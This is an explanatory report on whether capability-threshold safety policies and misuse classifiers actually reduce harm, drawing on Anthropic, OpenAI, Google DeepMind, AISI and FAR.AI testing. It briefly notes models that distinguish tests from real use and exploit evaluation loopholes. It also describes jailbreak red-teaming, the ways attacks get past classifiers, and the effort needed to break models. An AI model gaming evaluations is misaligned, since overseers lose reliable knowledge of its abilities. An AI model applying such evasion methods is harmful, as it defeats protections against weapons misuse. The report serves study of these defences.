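# Do safeguards triggered by dangerous-capability thresholds reduce harm?

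## How a capability threshold is meant to lower harm

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could help someone do very serious damage, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into critical computer systems. Many of these companies have published policies that tie the test results to protective measures. Such a policy names a level of dangerous ability in advance and commits the company to stronger protections once a model reaches that level, or once the company can no longer be confident that the model falls short of it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, the research group that introduced the idea. Nine of the twelve policies set capability thresholds, and all twelve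 companies promise measures against misuse of dangerous abilities.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped to produce, calls these promises "if-then commitments". If tests show that a model can meaningfully help novices make a weapon, the company adds security, controls on use and real-time monitoring. The tests examine a model, and a good deal has to go right before acting on their results reduces harm to people outside the company. A company could therefore run every test and turn on every protection it promised without preventing any harm.

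### Thresholds, safeguards, uplift and jailbreaks

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A developer or regulator sets this level in advance. A safeguard is a measure meant to keep people from using a model's dangerous capability for harm. Some safeguards screen what users ask and what the model answers, while others shut down abusive accounts or limit who may use the model. Companies also guard the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

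Most thresholds for weapons are based on uplift, the increase in an actor's chance of success, speed or scale that comes from using the model. Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers models that can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry covers models that give a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat.

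Measuring uplift requires a baseline. In the policy texts that METR collected, OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Those baselines are sensible for deciding whether a model is dangerous but poor for deciding whether safeguarding it reduces harm, since an attacker whom one company turns away in 2026 can try other models that did not exist in 2021. A model may therefore cross its threshold on a sound test and have safeguards that hold, yet the harm avoided may still be small.

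A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its safeguards should have refused. A universal jailbreak works across most harmful requests in a domain. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that biosecurity specialists described making these weapons as slow, dependent on skill and prone to failure, so an attacker would need help repeatedly over a long period. One leaked answer would not advance such a project much. Anthropic therefore aims its strongest protections at universal jailbreaks, and its announcement states that they are not meant to stop narrower ones or to keep commonly available single facts from users. Anthropic also discounts jailbreaks that badly degrade the model's abilities, because a weakened model is unlikely to help an attacker much. A company that calls a safeguard robust may therefore not mean that it blocks every harmful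 answer.

### The causal chain

For a threshold policy to lower harm by denying attackers help, six things have to hold:

1. The company's tests correctly flag the model as having, or being close to, the dangerous capability.
2. The company deploys the safeguard that the threshold calls for.
3. The safeguard resists people who try to get round it.
4. It thereby denies attackers help that would have been useful to them.
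5. The attackers find no equal substitute, whether another model, a textbook or a skilled accomplice.
6. Fewer attacks follow, or smaller ones.

The links roughly multiply. A safeguard that stops nine attackers in ten prevents no harm if all nine would have failed anyway, or if all nine can get the same help elsewhere right away. Similarly, an accurate medical test helps patients only if the treatment it leads to works, and treating someone for a disease they don't have may cause side effects without curing anything.

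A test can wrongly indicate a dangerous capability and trigger an unnecessary safeguard, or it can miss a real one and trigger none. Missed capabilities have become harder to rule out. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from ordinary use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

Safeguards can also cover only part of what a threshold describes. Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold concerns four classes of weapon, but at launch the matching classifiers (models that screen requests and answers) covered only biological weapons, which may well have been the right priority.

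Whether blocked help would have been useful depends on what else stood in the attacker's way. Someone who wants to build a weapon needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Bengio and colleagues find it difficult to assess how far material barriers still hold such people back. A refusal changes little if the barriers are high, but it could matter a great deal if they are low or if the model can talk a beginner through the practical work.

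Safeguards lower harm mainly through denial, but monitoring can also expose an attacker whom the safeguard failed to stop, which lets the company close the account. People who expect to be caught may not try. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns users that extra safety checks can slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. If a safeguard keeps defenders from finding flaws before criminals do, the resulting harm should be weighed against the harm the safeguard prevents.

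### Activations in 2025: safeguards as a precaution

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally grouped protections into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until May 2025 the company ran all its models under ASL-2, which included training models to refuse dangerous weapons requests and defending the weights against opportunistic thieves. When it released Claude Opus 4 that month, it activated ASL-3 for the first time, adding classifiers and tighter security for the weights.

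Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. It reported that the model clearly outperformed its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tasks used as proxies for weapons work. Anthropic had also engaged outside specialists for red-teaming (authorised attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour or defeat safeguards), and some of them found the model qualitatively different from any they had tested before. Anthropic concluded that it "could not rule out" the need for ASL-3. That was enough under its policy, which applied the higher standard if a model reached the capability threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic kept the option of returning to ASL-2 if further testing cleared the model.

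OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks for users. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI classed as High for biological risk. In the *ChatGPT agent system card*, its report on testing, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI made the same decision, in nearly the same words, for the reasoning model in GPT-5. Google DeepMind also added protections because its tests could not rule out the danger, according to an interim update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

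*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a commentary on the OpenAI launch, reports that the agent scored about the same as earlier models, such as OpenAI's o3, on tests of dangerous capability. It also observes that the safeguards were "load-bearing" for the first time, meaning that OpenAI argued the system was safe because of its protections, where it had previously been able to argue that its models lacked the dangerous abilities. The similar scores suggest that the change came more from how OpenAI judged its own uncertainty than from a measured increase in capability.

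These decisions were reasonable. Waiting for proof that a model can help make a weapon is an unattractive safety policy, and Anthropic also wanted to find the faults in its protections before it needed them. But acting as a precaution makes the benefit hard to establish afterwards. If Claude Opus 4 could not have given a novice significant help making a weapon, its ASL-3 classifiers prevented no weapons attack, however many requests they blocked. A year without attacks after activation would also prove little, because Anthropic could not say whether the unprotected model would have made a difference.

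### Astra and the "Critical" threshold

The case of GPT-6 Astra is different, at least at the start of the chain. OpenAI's framework has a level above High, called Critical, which requires safeguards during a model's development as well as before its release. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

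On 7 August 2026, OpenAI again began with a precautionary finding, announcing in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. By 1 September it had concluded that the model met the threshold. OpenAI reported that Astra had discovered and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities during a test built around 20 recently disclosed ones. In expert-led assessments, the model also turned new flaws in a hardened browser into a working attack that took control beyond the browser. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, at first giving only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities.

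Astra's developer found evidence that the model has a capability worth guarding, and it also decided that its own safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The capability finding seems safer to take on trust than the safeguards judgment, because a developer has little obvious reason, beyond publicity, to exaggerate the danger of a product it is about to sell. That finding doesn't show that the safeguards work, though it does mean that their failure could do more harm.

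### The 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy

Between these events, Anthropic changed its policy, which many others had used as a model for their own. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped the earlier commitment to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate protections in place. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, gives the company's two main reasons. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful rivals would take the lead. It also argued that the old rules gave it a motive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly measures or even a halt.

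That second reason concerns the first step. A threshold triggers safeguards only if someone announces that a model has crossed it, and under most of these policies that person works for the company that bears the cost of the safeguards. The new version eases the pressure by requiring less of the company after an announcement. Stronger measures, such as defences against theft of model weights by the most capable states, are now recommendations for the whole industry. The company still commits to keep at least its ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever competitors do, and to publish a Risk Report every three to six months.

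In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back a release if a safeguard was missing, but it did not weaken any existing safeguard. Anthropic (2026) added in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Williams and Freund at first took a rather negative view of the change but came to see it more favourably, partly because the old commitment already contained an escape clause and they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They remain concerned that the new reporting relies largely on the company's own account of itself. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions by 8 July.

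### Four grades of evidence

When a company or a researcher claims that a safeguard works, the claim can mean any of four things, in rising order of difficulty:

1. **The safeguard exists.** The company has put in place what it promised. System cards and audits can show this.
2. **It resists testing.** Red-teamers tried to defeat it, under stated conditions, and mostly failed or needed a great deal of time.
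3. **It changes what real attackers do.** They give up, get less help, lose their accounts or go elsewhere.
4. **It lowers harm.** Attacks are fewer or smaller than they would have been without it.

A higher grade does not follow from a lower one. Red-team results may not carry over to criminals, because red-teamers work to an agreed brief and report what they find, while criminals keep successful methods secret. Attackers who switch to another model have changed their behavior, but their victims may be no better off. The fourth grade requires an estimate of what would have happened without the safeguard, which nobody can observe. Uplift trials, in which researchers compare how people perform a task with and without a model, don't fit neatly on this scale. They measure how much help a safeguard could withhold, and they test volunteers rather than actual attackers.

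The policies seldom state how well a safeguard must perform. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published policies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The scores cover written commitments, so a company may do better or worse in practice. The criteria require each company to pair a measurable sign of danger with a measurable sign that the protection works, and to keep checking the protection in use, because attackers' methods change even when the model does not. Every company scored below 25% on specifying how much risk it will accept, often because its policy used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, which lets a safeguard satisfy the policy before anyone has decided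 how well it must perform.

The 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues, which draws on evidence published before December 2025, finds limited evidence on how effective safeguards are across the many real-world uses of AI, and wide differences in how much developers disclose. In their interim update, Bengio and colleagues say the evidence is limited partly because companies develop and release models so quickly that researchers struggle to test safeguards under realistic conditions or gather systematic data. This doesn't show that safeguards fail, and the 2026 report also rates filtering requests and answers as a very effective way to reduce misuse risks, though some attacks get past it. Both judgements can be right, because a filter may do very well at the second grade even if nobody has measured its effect at the third and fourth.

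## Misuse classifiers and their developers' tests

The filters that Bengio and colleagues rate highly are mostly misuse classifiers, which screen requests, responses or a model's internal activity for prohibited content. Companies add them because training a model to refuse has not been enough. Anthropic's research post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, relying on its training alone, refused only 14% of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. A classifier is a separate component, so engineers can train it for one job and replace it without retraining the main model.

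Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published detailed accounts of how their classifiers work. Each company designed and paid for the tests it reports, and chose what would count as a successful attack.

### From written rules to a trained classifier

Anthropic's method, described in full in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary English that names the content to block and the content to allow. In the version for chemical weapons, the rules prohibit content on acquiring, producing and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, and on evading the checks that suppliers run on orders. They permit content on topics such as the chemistry of cooking, batteries, common medicines and school laboratory work. Sharma and colleagues found the permitted list essential for limiting refusals of harmless requests,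 presumably because a classifier trained without it learns to treat all chemistry as suspect.

Anthropic then produces labelled examples by giving the rules to a "helpful-only" model, one not trained to refuse, and having it write questions on every topic in the constitution, along with harmful and harmless answers. Engineers create more examples by translating and rewording these and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also prompt a model to invent new attacks, and they add harmless questions from outside contractors. Because the data is synthetic, staff can respond to a new danger by editing the rules and generating new examples.

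Anthropic then trains language models on these examples. In the 2025 system, an input classifier reads the user's prompt and an output classifier reads the answer as the main model writes it. After each token (a word or piece of a word), the output classifier uses the text written so far to estimate the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate rises above a set threshold, the system stops the answer.

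When the classifier stops an answer partway through, the user has already seen the beginning. Sharma and colleagues therefore checked 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts to see whether the classifier had stopped them in time. In 117 answers (1.17%), the part a user would have seen contained harmful information.

A classifier with a lower threshold stops more attacks but also refuses more harmless requests. A claim about how many attacks it stops therefore means little without the share of ordinary traffic it refuses at the same threshold.

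### Cascades and probes

Running a second language model over every conversation is expensive, and judging questions and answers separately can miss an answer that looks innocent alone but harmful beside its question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic replaced its two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. In human red-teaming, the new classifier roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious faults, but it cost 50% more to run than the pair it replaced.

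Anthropic reduced the compute needed by using a cascade, in which a lightweight screen scores every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate classifier. Because the screen doesn't refuse anything itself, engineers can set it to flag exchanges readily without annoying many users.

The cheapest screen is a probe. Whenever a model produces a token, its layers compute long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds the results together with a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

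p = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* stands for the activations, *w* for the weights, *b* for the constant, and σ for a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a probe on a mid-sized open model, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. They also average the probe's score over 16 tokens during training, so that a whole conversation isn't flagged because of one odd word.

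In the production version, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The system then adds their scores, weighting the probe's at 55% and the classifier's at 45%. About 500 of every million exchanges end in a flag. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. On its own, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did.

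When a classifier flags a conversation, Anthropic's system blocks the answer. A developer could instead pass the conversation to a weaker model, which would still serve an innocent user, but this only makes sense if that model is below the capability threshold. Staff can also review flagged conversations or investigate accounts that repeatedly trigger the classifiers. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers the protections activated for Claude Opus 4, also describes a slower layer of monitoring. More powerful classifiers check traffic afterwards, when no user is waiting for a reply, for jailbreaks that the live system missed.

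### The 2025 tests

Anthropic ran its first large test through HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties, which reward people for reporting faults. About 800 people applied, Anthropic invited 405 of them, and 183 took an active part. Anthropic gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got answers to all ten. Another language model scored the answers against a checklist, and an answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as the helpful-only model's answer. Anthropic paid $95,000 in all.

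None of the 113 reports that the testers submitted passed on all ten questions, and nine passed on more than six. Under a stricter rule, which required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed on more than five questions, though the best tester reached six by combining several reports. One report at first appeared to succeed completely. Anthropic traced it to a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had correctly flagged the answer, so a real attacker would still have got the answer.

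Anthropic reports "over 3,000 hours" for this test, which is the low end of an estimate that averaged 4,720 hours. Even the average is only about 26 hours per active tester. Total hours can overstate how thorough the testing was, because a thousand people who each try for an hour may never find an attack that takes one skilled person a week.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, which was too much for a commercial product. Anthropic then built a more practical system, which raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing by 23.7%. The abstract gives these figures, the paper's best-known on overhead, right after the 3,000 hours of red-teaming, but the red-teamers attacked the prototype. Anthropic tested the later system only with automated prompts, which succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% of the time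 with them. This test used a more lenient rule, which counted an attack as successful if the answer covered a quarter of the unguarded model's topics and at least two harmful ones.

The 0.38-point increase amounts to 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic reports that it was not statistically significant. The system also covered only chemical weapons. Broader coverage led to more wrongful refusals, at least with the techniques of early 2025. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same improved method to the broader rules from the human test, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

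There is still good evidence that most of the protection came from the classifiers. On a sample of the human testers' own prompts, a helpful-only model gave a passing answer 16% of the time, and refusal training lowered that only to 14%. The input classifier lowered it to 2%, and the two classifiers together lowered it to 0.5%. The helpful-only model's rate was low because testers had often altered their questions so much that even a model without safeguards no longer answered the original one.

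Sharma and colleagues also tried to estimate how their results would affect an attacker whose project has many steps, all of which must succeed. They assumed that each step works 95% of the time with an unguarded model. With a guarded one, the attacker gets a detailed answer 60% of the time and otherwise a half-detailed answer, which works only 50% of the time. The chance of success per step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 77%. Over 50 steps, the attacker's chance of finishing falls from about 8% to about two in a million. They describe this as a reduction of five orders of magnitude and stress that the calculation is only illustrative.

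That caution is needed because nearly all of the reduction comes from assuming that one failed step ends the project. If attackers could try each step twice, with the same chances each time, one using the unguarded model would finish about 88% of the time and one using the guarded model about 7%. The classifiers would then cut the chance of success by a factor of 13, not tens of thousands. Sharma and colleagues concede that real novices could probably recover from some errors by asking again. Neither number is a measurement, though a thirteenfold reduction would still be worth having.

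### The public demonstration

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to anyone who wanted to attack it. The challenge lasted a week and had eight questions about chemical weapons. Two days in, the company added prizes of $10,000 and $20,000. Anthropic counted 339 participants, all of whom had got past the first question. They spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 conversations.

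Four participants cleared all eight levels, all in the last two days of the seven-day contest. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak, which it defined as a single strategy that drew detailed answers to all eight questions. A second participant's strategy was borderline because it needed substantial changes for some questions and supplied parts of one answer itself. The other two got answers to all eight questions but had no single strategy that met the contest's definition. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

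In its safeguards report, Anthropic estimates that the four needed an average of 50 hours each, and at least 33. All of them therefore worked longer than the average tester in the earlier bounty. The demonstration used a different system with a different balance between robustness and refusals, so a direct comparison is unreliable, but the result suggests that the earlier test might have gone differently with more persistent testers.

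Anthropic points out two ways in which the demonstration was easier than a real attack. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether each answer was good enough, whereas someone building a weapon would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal operation it could have patched them. In one experiment, the company retrained a classifier on variations of attacks from the first half of its red-teaming data, which lowered the success rate of attacks from the second half from 11% to 0.53%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation took an hour or two, but deploying the new version could take days.

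When Anthropic activated these protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it acknowledged that the deployed classifiers were smaller than those its red-teamers had attacked, and it did not guarantee that they were equally robust. It set a fairly modest target, expecting effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. That target is sensible for stopping someone who needs help over many weeks, since a jailbreak that works today may fail tomorrow, but someone who needs only an afternoon of help could wait for a day when a jailbreak is available.

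### Constitutional Classifiers++

For the 2026 system, Anthropic again recruited testers through HackerOne and offered top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign. Testers had eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a "high-risk vulnerability" if it gets the model to answer more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. They compare four designs by how many such attacks testers found per thousand attempts.

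| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost of classifiers (oldest = 100) | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

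The production system is the cascade with a probe. Its testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to develop. No attack got the system to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, a summary for general readers, puts the added computing at about 1% if the system runs on Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 design. Such a small increase removes one of the main excuses for leaving a model unprotected.

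The gain in robustness is less certain because it rests on a single discovery. If the production system had been as weak as the oldest design in the table, testers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts on average, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. This calculation makes the evidence look stronger than it is because it treats discoveries as independent, when one very skilled tester can account for several. Anthropic also changed the rules between campaigns. For the two newest designs, it gave testers sample questions with marking schemes, replaced half of the questions, and raised the reward for attacks that answered every question while lowering it for attacks that answered fewer. Some of these changes probably made attacks easier to find, and others may have discouraged people from reporting partial attacks.

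Anthropic's claim that no one has found a universal jailbreak against the production system depends on how "universal jailbreak" is defined. The one attack that testers found obtained answers to at least six of eight questions. Early in their paper, Cunningham and colleagues describe universal jailbreaks as strategies that work on "a majority of target queries", which would include this attack, but the rule they apply to the results requires all eight answers. The difference matters to anyone comparing studies. It may matter less to a would-be attacker, for whom six detailed answers could be enough or could be useless, depending on which two are missing.

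According to a footnote, expert red-teamers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, the design just before the production system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty participants had found no jailbreak that got answers to every question as full as an unguarded model's. A bounty measures what its participants can do in the time they choose to spend, and stronger attackers may have no interest in the prize.

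Many jailbreaks also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, while applying two attacks that had worked on the older classifiers. Accuracy dropped from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that others could find jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less.

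Anthropic measured the 0.05% refusal rate in a month-long "shadow deployment" in December 2025, in which the classifiers scored real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The company's summary calls this an 87% drop from the original system, which is right if that means the research version, with its 0.38 points. The drop is only about a third when measured against the older classifiers in the table, which had a rate of 0.073% on live traffic. The production system flags slightly more than either of the two designs that came just before it. Most of the improvement in refusals therefore came before Anthropic added the probe, which mainly made the system use much less compute.

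### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind has also deployed probes to detect cyber misuse. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained their probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and examined only what users send, not the model's answers. Cyber misuse is hard to classify because attackers and defenders often ask nearly the same question. Someone who asks how a known break-in worked may be planning another or writing a training course.

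Their cascade uses two thresholds on the probe's score. It lets requests with very low scores through, flags those with very high scores, and sends the rest to a full language model for a decision. When the probe deferred about 8% of cases to the language model, the cascade made fewer errors than either one alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of using the language model for everything. However, the error bars are wide, and the researchers warn against reading much into the ranking of the best methods.

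These tests measured whether a classifier put each request in the right category, whereas Anthropic's testers tried to get useful answers out of a guarded model. Google's researchers assembled the test sets in-house, partly from prompts that security specialists had written or labelled, and they report no outside bounty. The probe they selected missed 8.6% of short, undisguised attack requests and 42.5% of requests that another model had reworked to get past a monitor. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as the classifier, missed 20.7% of the reworked requests but wrongly flagged 14.1% of harmless security questions, about twice as many as the probe.

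The simplest kind of probe, which averages its score over the whole prompt, missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts. The design the researchers selected takes the highest average over any short stretch of text and missed only 3%, even though they had trained it only on short prompts. The researchers say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Anthropic's evidence is stronger on this point because its bounties exposed its classifiers to people who were trying to adapt.

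Google's choice of thresholds also makes security professionals the people most likely to be wrongly flagged. The researchers counted a false alarm on ordinary, unrelated traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, and a false alarm on a harmless security question as less than half as bad as a missed attack. This choice is defensible for a company with hundreds of millions of ordinary users.

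### How often a flag is right

Malicious requests for help with weapons are presumably very rare, and this has a large effect on what a flag can tell anyone. Suppose that a developer handles a million exchanges and its classifier flags 500 of them, which is the 0.05% that Anthropic reported. Suppose also, with invented figures, that one exchange in the million is malicious and that the classifier catches 90% of such cases. The expected number of correct flags is then 0.9, and the share of flags that are correct is

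(0.9 × 1) / 500 = 0.0018, or about 0.18%.

More than 499 of the 500 flags are on queries from people who meant no harm, even though the classifier does not flag 99.95% of traffic and misses only one attack in ten. The paper's 0.05% counts every flag, but Anthropic's summary can describe it as refusals of harmless queries because the two rates are almost the same under these assumptions.

A more sensitive classifier would hardly make flags more trustworthy. If it caught every malicious exchange and still flagged 500, the share of correct flags would rise only to 0.2%. If malicious requests were ten times as common, the share would be 1.8%. To make flags much more trustworthy, the developer has to remove false flags or use other evidence.

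This may be tolerable for an automatic block. The innocent user loses one answer and can rephrase, and blocking 500 exchanges to stop one attempt at a weapon seems worthwhile if the attempt was serious. Human review is harder to justify. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag, the 500 take about 42 hours and turn up, on average, slightly less than one real case. A service with 100 million exchanges a day would produce 50,000 flags daily, enough to occupy more than 500 reviewers full-time. A single flag is also far too weak a reason to close an account or call the police.

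A reviewer can learn much more from the pattern of flags across an account than from a single flag. According to Anthropic's threat model, a weapons project needs dozens of questions, so an attacker who sends 30 harmful requests would set off about 27 flags at the same 90% rate. If false flags fall at random, an ordinary user with 100 exchanges has about a 5% chance of at least one and about a 2 in 100,000 chance of three or more.

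False positives fall disproportionately on scientists. Sharma and colleagues found that the rise in refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions than for traffic as a whole. In Anthropic's retraining experiment, the share of harmless graduate-level biology questions that the classifier wrongly flagged rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Those figures come from an experimental classifier on a difficult test set and may be well above the rate a working biologist encounters today, but they are hundreds of times higher than 0.05%. At a rate of 20%, a biologist who asked 100 such questions would get about 20 flags, and the account would look much like the attacker's. Reviewers would then have to judge the content of the conversations, which takes expertise as well as time.

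### What a narrow classifier lets through

Anthropic's main answer to this problem is to keep the classifiers narrow. Its safeguards report focuses on novices who need prolonged help with the kinds of weapon the company considers most likely. Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker against someone who needs only a little guidance or takes a different route to a weapon. It judged those threats less likely and did not read its own standard as requiring strong assurance against them.

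In Anthropic's May 2025 coverage tests, the classifiers blocked every exchange from an internal trial in which people had planned a biological attack. They also blocked 64.6% of WMDP, a public set of questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge, and 72.3% of the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers expert questions about viruses. Anthropic did not aim for 100% on either set, because both deliberately leave out the most dangerous material. But a virologist might have good reason to ask the questions in the virology test, so blocking most of them is hard to reconcile with the idea that a narrow classifier does not interfere with research.

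Widening the rules to cover more of biology would catch some attackers who now get through, but it would also mean refusing more researchers. The gap in early 2025 between 0.38 points for chemical weapons alone and about 1.74% for a broader set of weapons gives some idea of the increase in refusals, though newer techniques have surely lowered it. Wider rules may not stop skilled attackers, however many researchers are refused. An expert who wants to modify a pathogen may ask a question in the same words as a colleague working on a vaccine. If the classifier's only input is the conversation, no threshold can separate the two, so a developer who wants to stop one and help the other needs to know who is asking.

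## What outside testers found

Anthropic and Google DeepMind chose the questions and the pass marks when they tested their own classifiers. Outside testers choose their own, and they can try the same attacks on models from several companies. At the extremes, testers broke one model in ten minutes and failed to break another with 1,500 different attacks. Some of the variation in results reflects differences between safeguards, and the rest comes from what the testers tried and what they counted as success.

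### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has studied more than 30 advanced models since November 2023. Its red-teamers work with the companies, posing as attackers and trying to extract answers that company policy forbids. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) reports a universal jailbreak for every system tested, though AISI sets no fixed cut-off for what counts as one. These jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden information, with roughly the same accuracy as a similar model without safeguards.

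AISI also compared two leading systems released six months apart, which it does not name. An expert red-teamer got past the first system's protections against biological misuse in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second system took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and the red-teamer had to develop a new attack. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

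Two timings are weak evidence for such a multiple. If each comes from a single search and every hour of searching has the same chance of success, search times vary widely, and a measured ratio of 42 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true ratio anywhere from about 1.1 to more than 1,600. The kind of attack is better evidence of progress than the multiple, because the first system had a publicly known vulnerability, while an expert had to find a new one in the second.

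AISI found the progress uneven. Some recent systems could still be broken with simple, widely available jailbreaks, while others resisted specialists for many hours. A single model could be much harder to break in biology than in other fields, partly because some monitoring components cover only one kind of misuse. Systems also answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

More capable models were not reliably harder to break. When AISI compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, the test scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much effort a company puts into building and testing its defences. A company can therefore improve weak safeguards, but it cannot assume that a more capable model will be safer.

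AISI has since tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for cyber misuse. OpenAI describes the model's protections as its "strongest set of safeguards to date" in the *GPT-5.5* system card. AISI's red-teamers developed a universal jailbreak against them in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over several turns. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the new version worked.

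The seven-hour result in 2025 came from a test on biology, which companies defend most heavily, while the six-hour result in 2026 came from a test on cyber misuse, which is harder to screen. Safeguards may therefore have improved even though the two times are similar.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four companies

AISI's public report mostly leaves out model names, so readers cannot tell which companies have weak safeguards. FAR.AI, a research organisation that red-teams advanced models, names the models it tests. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried the same 1,500 attacks on four companies' flagship models in June and July 2026: SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

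The researchers built their attacks from 67 components, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They adapted most of the components from papers, public code and online communities. A computer picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand. The researchers fixed every attack in advance and did not adjust it to a model's answers.

They tried the attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half of the requests were technical questions that outside specialists had reviewed, and the other half stated a harmful aim more plainly. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers eliminated attacks in three rounds, separately for each model and domain:

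1. Each attack faced 8 requests per domain and had to succeed on at least half.
2. Survivors faced 24 new requests and again had to succeed on at least half.
3. The remaining attacks faced all 72 requests and had to succeed on at least 75%.

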